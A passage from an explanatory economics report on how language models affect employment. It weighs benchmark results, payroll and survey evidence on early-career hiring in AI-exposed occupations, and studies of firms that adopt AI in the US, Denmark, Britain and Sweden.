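Both tests leave out the conversations through which a client and a worker usually settle what the client wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that high scores will lead people to delegate more tasks to AI, but not to automate whole jobs. AI appears to be improving steadily across many kinds of ordinary text task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, after collecting more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers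 of AI's performance on over 6,000 such tasks.

### The cost of checking

Models finish GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, according to Axios, but someone still has to check the result. Suppose an employer always tries the model first, and a professional redoes the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. If the task takes a professional *T* hours, the model passes with probability *p* and checking takes *c* hours, the average time is

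*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*.

This saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. If checking takes an hour, a seven-hour GDPval task takes about 2.1 hours on average with GPT-5.5's score, a saving of 71 per cent. A 29-hour freelance project takes 25.4 hours with Fable 5's score, a saving of 12 per cent. If checking the project took five hours, the employer would save time by not using the model. The calculation overstates the model's benefit by assuming that the checker never misses bad work, and understates it by assuming that a failed draft is useless.

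Larger benchmark gains are weakly correlated with faster growth in use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval in 19 types of business department with the growth in each department's use of the most advanced models. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Differences in benchmark gains would account for about 12 per cent of the variation in growth (0.34²), and with only 19 departments even that could be due to chance.

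### Productivity and the number of jobs

Suppose the claims handlers from the earlier examples spend 40 per cent of their time on letters, and a language model halves the time letters take. Each claim then takes 80 per cent of the time it used to, so output per worker rises by 25 per cent (1/0.8 = 1.25). An experiment could measure this gain precisely without showing whether the industry will employ fewer people.

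That depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 2 per cent. If prices fall in step with the labour needed per unit, to 80 per cent of their old level, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^ε, where ε is the elasticity. The labour needed changes by a factor of

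1.25^ε / 1.25 = 1.25^(ε − 1).

The industry needs about 11 per cent less labour if the elasticity is 0.5, 25 per cent more if it is 2, and the same amount if it is 1.

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost, that the AI is free and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that wages stay constant, that the elasticity is the same at every price and that nothing but price affects demand. The results are sensitive to these assumptions. If firms keep the saving and don't cut prices, they need 20 per cent less labour whatever the elasticity. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, the price falls by 10 per cent instead of 20. Even with an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by only 23 per cent, and the labour needed falls by about 1 per cent. In an industry where wages are a modest part of the cost, higher productivity therefore creates jobs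 only if customers respond very strongly to price.

Making insurance claims cheaper to handle probably wouldn't increase demand much, because cheaper paperwork doesn't cause more car accidents. If programming became cheaper, people might pay for many projects that they wouldn't have paid for before. A firm can also grow while its industry shrinks, if lower prices let it take customers from rivals.

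### How AI can help novices and reduce their hiring

Suppose the insurer has ten experienced handlers, who each settle ten claims a day, and ten novices, who each settle six. Together they settle 160 claims a day. With a language model, the experienced handlers settle 11 each and the novices nine, for a total of 200. The novices' output has risen by 50 per cent and the experienced handlers' by 10 per cent, much as in the early studies. But if there are still only 160 claims a day and the insurer keeps its experienced staff, they settle 110 and leave 50, which is enough work for only six of the novices.

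The insurer could instead keep the novices and dismiss experienced handlers. If pay hasn't changed, novices have become better value, so some employers may hire more of them. Others may hire fewer, either because they find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone or because they want experienced people to check the model's work.

Beginners' tasks may also be the easiest to hand over completely. Mercor, which makes AI benchmarks, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from one of its benchmarks without using AI. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they scored about 37 per cent on average, with most attempts taking between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The study was small and covered four well-defined tasks, but chance is unlikely to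 explain so large a gap.

If Mercor had let half of the accountants use Claude, they would presumably have scored far above 37 per cent, and the study would have reported a large gain for novices. An employer seeing that result might ask whether it needs a junior accountant for these tasks. Workplace trials cannot settle that question, because they include only people who already have the job. If employers decide they don't need juniors, AI could contribute to falling early-career employment, which the next section examines in payroll records.

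### Outside the experiments

Experiments usually change the tool but not the rest of the workplace. In the Taobao trial, a chatbot still took the first message, and the same software still assigned customers to agents. An employer free to reorganise might let the chatbot settle most refunds and keep people for disputes, which could save far more labour than the trial suggests. Reorganisation takes time, which may be one reason AI has so far added little, if anything, to US productivity growth, a puzzle that Barton's study set out to explain.

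People may also supervise models less carefully as the models improve. Ni and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua in which workers often put in less effort as their AI tools improved. For example, a handler who has approved 200 correct letters may not read the next one closely.

GDPval's score does not measure how serious an error is. A report that loses to a professional's because its layout is confusing counts the same as one that loses because it wrongly rejects a valid insurance claim. An insurer is liable for the rejected claim, and one such mistake can cost more than many hours of saved work. It may therefore keep a person to approve decisions even if the model makes fewer mistakes.

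Short experiments can't show what happens to skills over a career. Cruces and colleagues gave participants another module without AI after the AI-assisted task, and differences in education and skill still affected how well they did. Novices who use an assistant for years might learn from its suggestions, or they might never learn to handle a difficult claim without it. An insurer that hires six novices instead of ten will have fewer experienced handlers to promote in ten years, and it has to decide how many to hire before it knows how many it will need.

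## Payroll and household data compared across occupations

Payroll records can show whether employers now hire fewer junior workers. The best-known US study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised a year later with data through June 2026. They report six facts about employment since ChatGPT appeared, which they call descriptive because their methods cannot establish how much of the change AI caused.

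### The 19 per cent gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. ADP also gives money to the lab where the researchers work. They include only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and their sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of tasks, and follow employment in each group by age.

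There is no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The second fact concerns early-career workers, those aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They have 89, and

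0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so young workers' employment is 19 per cent below where it would have been. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the shortfall, 10 of the 21 missing workers, comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Some of that growth could itself be a result of AI. Suppose there are 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others, and AI leads 50 people who would have become claims handlers to train as electricians instead. The exposed occupations then have 950 young workers and the others have 1,050, a gap of 9.5 per cent, although the exposed occupations have lost only 5 per cent of their young workers and nobody is out of work. The 19 per cent therefore measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in other occupations, not how many of them AI has put out of work.

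The exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of early-career workers in November 2022, so an 11 per cent fall in those jobs cut the age group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations offset about four percentage points of that, leaving a total fall of 1.9 per cent. Early-career workers held only 7.4 per cent of all jobs in a similar sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for its monthly dashboard. The fall in exposed occupations was therefore about 0.5 per cent of all jobs (0.11 × 0.57 × 0.074), which is why the first two facts can both be true.

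The dashboard shows the clearest age divide among software developers and customer service representatives, with large falls in early-career employment and growth among workers over about 35. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed, and employment among home health aides has grown most for the youngest workers. But exposure is far from a perfect predictor of early-career employment, which rose in about 30 per cent of occupations in the most exposed fifth and about 60 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

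### The newest figures, and women and men

The third fact is that the gap has grown, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. In July 2026, the latest month for which ADP seems to have published a summary, early-career employment in highly exposed jobs was 3.0 per cent lower than a year earlier. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, counts this in *Canaries Dashboard* as the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline. Richardson puts the June decline at 4.3 per cent, but one month of smaller decline is little evidence that the trend is turning. Early-career employment in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months, so the gap has recently widened because employment fell in exposed jobs, not because it grew in the least exposed ones.

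Workers aged 26 to 30 show a milder version of the same pattern. In the year to July, their employment fell 2.1 per cent in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8 per cent in the least exposed ones.

In the dashboard's sample, 43.8 per cent of women and 32.4 per cent of men work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Since November 2022, employment in that fifth has fallen by 4.5 per cent a year among early-career women and 2.5 per cent among early-career men. In the least exposed fifth, it has grown by 1.3 per cent a year for early-career women and 2.7 per cent for early-career men. The gap between the two fifths is 5.8 percentage points for women and 5.2 for men, so exposure is associated with a similar setback for both, but a larger share of women work in the most exposed occupations. Over the past year, early-career women's employment has fallen by 3.6 per cent even in the least exposed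 occupations, which AI is unlikely to explain.

### Fewer hires

The fourth fact is that the gap comes from fewer hires, not more separations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears. Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates have also fallen, but more in the most exposed occupations. This would happen if many employers, like the insurer in the first section, replaced only some of the people who resigned.

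A general slowdown in hiring could produce part of this pattern even if AI had no effect. A slowdown affects new graduates more than people who already have jobs, because graduates need someone to hire them. *Class of 2026*, from the US think tank EPI, argues that a low hiring rate is a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, when they would be counted in the early-career figures.

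Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at occupations that few graduates enter and at workers aged 18 to 21, for whom the timing of entry differs less between exposed and unexposed jobs. They found a similar gap in both, although the figures for the younger group are noisy. The slowdown does not fully explain the gap, but it probably makes the gap more damaging for individuals because they have fewer other openings to turn to.

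### Delegated tasks and textbook knowledge

The fifth fact comes from comparing occupations by how people use Claude for their tasks. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured automation (which they treat as a sign of substitution), complementary use and total use. They then estimated how each was related to employment, holding the other two constant. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, early-career employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.8. This relationship weakens steadily with age and is close to zero for workers over 50. Complementary use has no clear relationship with early-career employment, but it is associated with growth about 2.4 points higher at ages 41 to 49.

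This is the best evidence in the study that AI itself is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would hurt young workers mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But the result depends on records from one company's users, and Yin and Ogut's estimates reversed direction when they replaced one set of Claude records with another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, got much the same result for automation whether they used records of consumer use alone or later records that add business use.

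AI might affect beginners more because they rely more on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals, than on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. For example, a language model can also supply the policy rules that a new claims handler has learned, while a colleague with 15 years' experience can tell when a garage is padding its bill. Researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles for how much they depend on each kind of knowledge. Early-career employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. After the researchers account for how many graduates an occupation employs, only the finding about tacit knowledge remains significant.

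Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their labour force, and it fell least in the states with the least use. By region, it fell by about 21 per cent in the West but only 7 per cent in the South. AI could explain these differences, but so could a slump in technology hiring, since many technology firms are in the West.

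### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

ChatGPT appeared eight months after US interest rates began to rise and shortly after a hiring boom in technology. To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared early-career employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018. They then adjusted the comparison for other characteristics of each occupation:

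| Adjusted for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms that depended on cheap financing.

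Leaving out technology firms shrinks the gap only slightly, and leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference. These results count against the explanation that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. They also count against explaining the gap by a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for US firms, because that change would mainly affect technology jobs.

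Trends before ChatGPT are a harder problem. Early-career employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when lockdowns hurt manual and service work more than office work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, whereas relative employment fell below that level and kept falling for more than three years.

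Their reply rules out a simple correction, but not a longer decline that began in 2020. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the nearly two and a half years from the peak to the release of ChatGPT, and 17 points in the just over three and a half years since. Both declines average about five points a year. This calculation uses only the endpoints, and the pandemic boom would have faded anyway, so the similar rates do not prove a single cause. But the figures show no sign that the decline sped up when language models arrived. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earliest declines mostly to other factors. In a February 2026 update, the fall in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024 when the broadest set of controls was used.

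Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to train and supervise from a distance, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler, whose work the ADP study discusses, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll data, the link grew stronger. Between 2019 and 2025, young people's share of new hires fell by about 1.1 percentage points in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Accounting for remote work increased this relative decline to 1.5 points.

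Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. They classified jobs as junior by role, whereas the payroll study used workers' ages, and neither choice is clearly better. A separate check suggests that AI exposure explains the gap better than remote work does, because the gap also appears among jobs that people have to do on site. The exposed on-site jobs include bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists.

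### Education

Of the three adjustments, only the one for education changes the estimate much. It halves the estimate to 9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. With all three adjustments, the estimate is 8.0 points and not significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, adjusting for education alone reduces the estimate from 19 points to 6.

The smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is better if graduates' jobs have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because lockdowns disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. But if AI threatens graduates' jobs because it is good at what people learn from books, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

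The payroll data can't settle whether AI or worse schooling for graduates explains the fall in employment, because few occupations in the data differ in exposure but not in education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so the adjusted estimate has to compare jobs that are not much alike. Occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree offer some evidence that AI is the cause. Among these, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. Worse schooling for graduates would not explain this difference, which extends to workers up to age 30.

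### Within firms and across the country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm, so that trouble at one firm could not explain the gap. Early-career employment fell by about 7 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11 per cent in the second most exposed, relative to the least exposed. Both declines are smaller than the headline gap, and the estimate for the most exposed fifth is sensitive to changes in the data. It was about 11 per cent in the 2025 version of the study, but dropped to about 5 per cent and was no longer significant when the researchers applied that version's rules for selecting firms to their corrected data. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth was robust to this change.

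The ADP sample is not a miniature of the US economy either. It has too many large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants. Because it follows a fixed set of firms, it also misses start-ups, where some young people may have found the jobs that larger firms no longer offer. (The researchers get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients.)

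In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, early-career employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the ADP data for the same period is much larger, at 13.2 points.

The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where exposed occupations trailed others by 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did 7 points worse in the payroll data but 25 points better in the survey. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau counts immigrants, which altered the weight given to each respondent. Without weights, the survey's overall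 gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, still far below the gap in ADP's payroll data. The payroll results are therefore more convincing for offices in professional services, information and finance than for the country as a whole.

### Government records and other surveys

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses administrative records that link workers to employers, so its results don't depend on which firms are ADP clients. The records can be compared by industry and state, but not by occupation. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. As in the ADP data, the main cause was a drop in hiring, which appeared in most sectors of the economy.

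The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of young workers, by which hires are divided, had fallen. An employer that once hired 40 young people a year for a young workforce of 100, and now hires 35 for one of 88, still has a hiring rate of about 40 per cent, although it hires five fewer young people a year.

Tucker also found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which may be too soon for the drop to be evidence of AI's effect. Few employers could have reorganised work around a chatbot within months, so any early effect would have to come from managers hiring less because of what they expected AI to do. Tucker found some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Unexpected changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to mid-2025. That is more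 than the ADP study's adjustment for interest rates would suggest, but it leaves most of the fall unexplained.

Anthropic, whose economists Massenkoff and McCrory devised the measure of observed exposure, has found tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, also reports slower employment growth in the most exposed occupations in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). These findings are consistent with those of the Budget Lab at Yale, one of several groups that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as finding no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. A loss confined to people in their early twenties would barely change a count of all workers.

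### Recent graduates

Counts by occupation don't show when a person gives up on one kind of work and takes another. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, avoided this problem by starting from what people studied. They scored each subject by the exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered before language models spread, then linked graduation records to employment and earnings in any industry.

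After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed subjects became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved from well-paid sectors, such as information, into shops, hotels and restaurants. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, adds that the differences shrink with time since graduation, partly because many graduates change jobs, but don't disappear in the period covered. Earnings in the most exposed subjects had also begun to weaken before ChatGPT, so, as in the ADP study, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from earlier trends. The study does show that the lost openings hurt individuals, and that not everyone found equally good work.

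Unemployment figures show much less change. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They found that recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer. Across occupations, they found some evidence linking remote work to higher unemployment in 2026.

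This need not conflict with the results for graduates in exposed subjects. A computer science graduate who works in a café is employed, so a fall in the quality of first jobs would not show up in an unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also mainly compare 2026 with earlier summers, some of them after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already harmed graduates by 2024, those earlier summers would be a poor baseline. Their results do count against the sudden collapse in 2026 that several business leaders had predicted.

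EPI argues that AI is probably not behind young people's difficulties in the job market, because unemployment has risen over the last three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, whose work is much less exposed to AI. It also notes that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. This is a good argument against AI as the main cause of a weak market for everyone under 25, but a weaker one against the claim that AI has reduced openings in particular occupations, since a general slowdown and a narrower AI effect can happen at the same time.

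### Pay

The ADP study found that base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI at any age, though lower demand for young workers might be expected to reduce their pay. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Firms rarely cut salaries, so they may adjust by hiring fewer people first. The records also leave out bonuses, commission, overtime and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

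Two studies of wages across occupations contradict each other. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used the household survey up to August 2025. They classed an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appeared in Claude conversations was above the median. They compared each exposed occupation with a mix of less exposed ones, weighted to match its earlier trend. Relative to these comparisons, weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 in 2010 prices, and unemployment hardly changed.

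The weighting makes a large difference. An ordinary difference-in-differences analysis gives a 1.2 percentage point rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but that figure is not credible because the two groups had followed different trends long before ChatGPT. The earnings result may also be flawed. Until April 2024 the survey recorded weekly pay above $2,884 as $2,884, and since then it has replaced the highest values with the average for the top 3 per cent of earners. High earners tend to work in exposed occupations, so this change could raise measured earnings there even if actual pay did not rise.

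Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. Across 321 occupations, they estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But the estimated fall is 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners show no significant effect. People use Claude mostly for office and computer work, so an effect concentrated among service workers suggests another cause, possibly the end of the unusually fast pay growth that low-paid workers had during the staff shortages after the pandemic.

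Together, these two studies give little reason to believe that AI has raised or lowered average wages. The evidence on new entrants is more consistent. Tucker found that early-career earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. The 13 per cent fall among new graduates is much larger because it includes people who took worse jobs elsewhere. Fewer graduates can be hired as junior programmers, for example, even if the salary for that job stays the same.

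## Firms that adopt AI, and freelance markets

If AI is the reason employers hire fewer young people, hiring of young people should have fallen most at the employers that use AI. Comparing occupations cannot test this, because it treats an insurer that has built a language model into its claims process the same as one that has never tried it. Several newer studies compare firms or workers that have taken up AI with similar ones that have not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this approach promising, but they could not use it because the firms in the ADP records are anonymous.

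### Problems with comparing adopters

This approach also has weaknesses, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink discuss in a 2026 paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster or hiring fewer beginners. Adoption is also hard to measure. An insurer with no official AI plans may have dozens of claims handlers who paste letters into ChatGPT, and most studies would count the firm as a non-adopter.

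Even with perfect measurement, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because one firm's adoption can affect its rivals. Suppose two insurers each employ 200 claims handlers. One starts using a language model, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. It grows to 210 handlers while its rival shrinks to 180. Comparing the two would suggest that adoption added 30 jobs, but together they employ ten fewer handlers than before.

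Managers may also act on what they expect AI to do. If both insurers stop hiring juniors because they think a model will soon write the letters, comparing the two firms won't show AI's effect on hiring.

### US firms that recruit people to integrate AI

The largest study of this kind is Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, last revised May 2026). They used LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. To find adopters, they searched nearly 200 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out adverts for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert by March 2025.

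Only 10,433 firms, or 3.7 per cent, meet this definition, but they account for about 16 per cent of the jobs in the data. They are unusual firms. The average adopter has 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half of the adopters are in information or professional services. Juniors make up a smaller share of their staff, and those juniors are twice as likely to work in highly exposed occupations. ("Junior" here refers to the level of the job, as estimated by Revelio Labs, and not to the worker's age.)

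Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar trends until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9 per cent at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm also gives a relative fall of about 9 per cent, so a general downturn at adopters cannot fully explain the decline. Within adopters, junior employment fell by about 7 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones.

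The adverts offer limited evidence of how the jobs themselves changed. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' adverts for juniors but not for seniors, although the result for juniors alone is only marginally significant. The researchers also checked whether AI had made up for this by letting juniors take over work that seniors used to do, and found no such shift.

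### How far junior hiring fell

The decline came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter, while about one fewer junior left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80 per cent, and British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* repeats the figure. But Hosseini and Lichtinger divide by an average of 5.1 junior hires across all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer out of 15 is a fall of about 27 per cent.

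Even 27 per cent may be too high, because the comparison uses numbers of hires. If every firm had cut junior hiring by a fifth, adopters would have made three fewer junior hires, and the other firms, which made about four, would have made just under one fewer. The gap would be more than two hires even if AI had no effect. The 9 per cent estimate for employment avoids this problem because it compares proportional changes.

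Junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI in all seven broad sectors that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined, from manufacturing to health care, so the result does not depend on technology firms. They also used a language model to sort universities into five tiers by prestige, and found that junior employment fell most among people from the middle tier and least among those from the top and bottom tiers. Graduates of the least prestigious universities tend to have jobs less exposed to AI, which may have protected them. Graduates of the most prestigious universities have the most exposed jobs, so exposure cannot explain why they did relatively well. Employers who need fewer juniors may keep the ones they value most.

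If AI caused the adopters' entire decline and did not affect other firms, it would lower junior employment across all these firms by only about 1 per cent, because adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors. Adoption in this narrow sense is therefore too rare to explain a large national fall.

### Whether adoption caused the decline

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, although only about one adopter in twenty had advertised for an integrator by then. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it posted its first such advert in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers saw ChatGPT and cut junior hiring in anticipation, because hiring less now is cheaper than dismissing people later. They point to IBM, whose chief executive said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for jobs that AI could replace.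 Their data cannot test this explanation, and the firms that later adopted AI may have been cutting junior jobs in 2023 for some other reason.

They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advert. Junior employment was stable for two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 per cent lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it does not fit easily with a fall that began in early 2023, because firms that adopted later should then have been losing juniors before they adopted.

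Higher interest rates seem less likely to explain the fall in junior hiring at these firms, because before 2022 their junior employment had not reacted more strongly than elsewhere to unexpected rate changes. Remote work is harder to rule out. Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so remote work could account for part of the fall.

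By contrast, *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, finds in earlier US data that exposed workers gained relative to others. It links government surveys of firms' use of AI in 2022 and 2023 to tax records. Those years capture little of what firms have done with language models, but the finding fits research on the 2010s, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, in which firms that invested in earlier kinds of AI grew faster than others.

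### Danish workers and workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers about their AI use rather than inferring it from job adverts. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, customer support staff and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about their own use of chatbots and their employer's policy. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

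Since November 2022, earnings and hours have changed by about the same amount for chatbot users as for similar colleagues who do not use them. The confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. Users do earn more than similar colleagues, by about 9 per cent if their employer encourages use and 4 per cent if it does not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Most users (85 per cent) say they spend the time saved on other tasks, which helps to explain why their hours have not fallen.

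These results for individuals are weak evidence about displacement, because everyone surveyed had a job in one of the exposed occupations in June 2024. The survey excluded anyone who had lost such a job and not found another. The comparison between workplaces is more useful for studying displacement, since the records include staff who have left.

About 43 per cent of the workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots. Their total hours did not change relative to other workplaces, and the estimates exclude effects above 2 per cent. The share of early-career workers on their staff did not change either. That share averages about 8 per cent, and the estimates exclude a change of more than a third of a percentage point, or about 4 per cent of the average. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise, so a moderate effect on software developers, for example, could have gone undetected.

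Early-career employment has in fact fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, among them software development, customer support and marketing. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share across the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose that every workplace encouraging chatbots had the largest fall that the estimates allow. The total effect would be

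0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or less than a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that other forces may be responsible, such as the state of the economy or employers who froze hiring before they had adopted anything.

The only clear change in the Danish records is that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT appeared. They moved especially into IT support and office work, where people can start without a specific qualification and choose their own tools. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few switched to affect the average. A chatbot may have helped them do unfamiliar work. But people who have just changed occupation also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, and people usually change jobs when offered better pay, so the 12-point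 difference does not measure how using a chatbot would affect a job seeker's earnings.

### Britain and Sweden

Two other European studies compare employers or jobs by their exposure to AI, so they cannot show the effects of adopting it. They can still help check whether the pattern in the US payroll records appears in other countries.

Klein Teeselink analysed 75 million periods of employment in Britain. By 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed firms had cut total employment by 4.5 per cent, according to British Progress. The analysis compares more and less exposed firms, and also more and less exposed occupations, as Klein Teeselink explains in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. The fall in total employment suggests broader losses than the US results, where older workers in exposed jobs have done well. Such a large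 effect by mid-2024 is a reason for caution, because few firms had reorganised around language models by then. British Progress raises remote work as an alternative explanation here too.

The Swedish results are closer to the American ones. Lodefalk and colleagues compared jobs within the same employer in a 2026 study summarised by Hosseini and Lichtinger. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs in the ADP data is similar, a fall of about 7 per cent.

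### Why the US and Danish results can both be true

The two studies of adopters seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things:

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Firm that advertised for staff to integrate AI | Workplace that encourages chatbot use |
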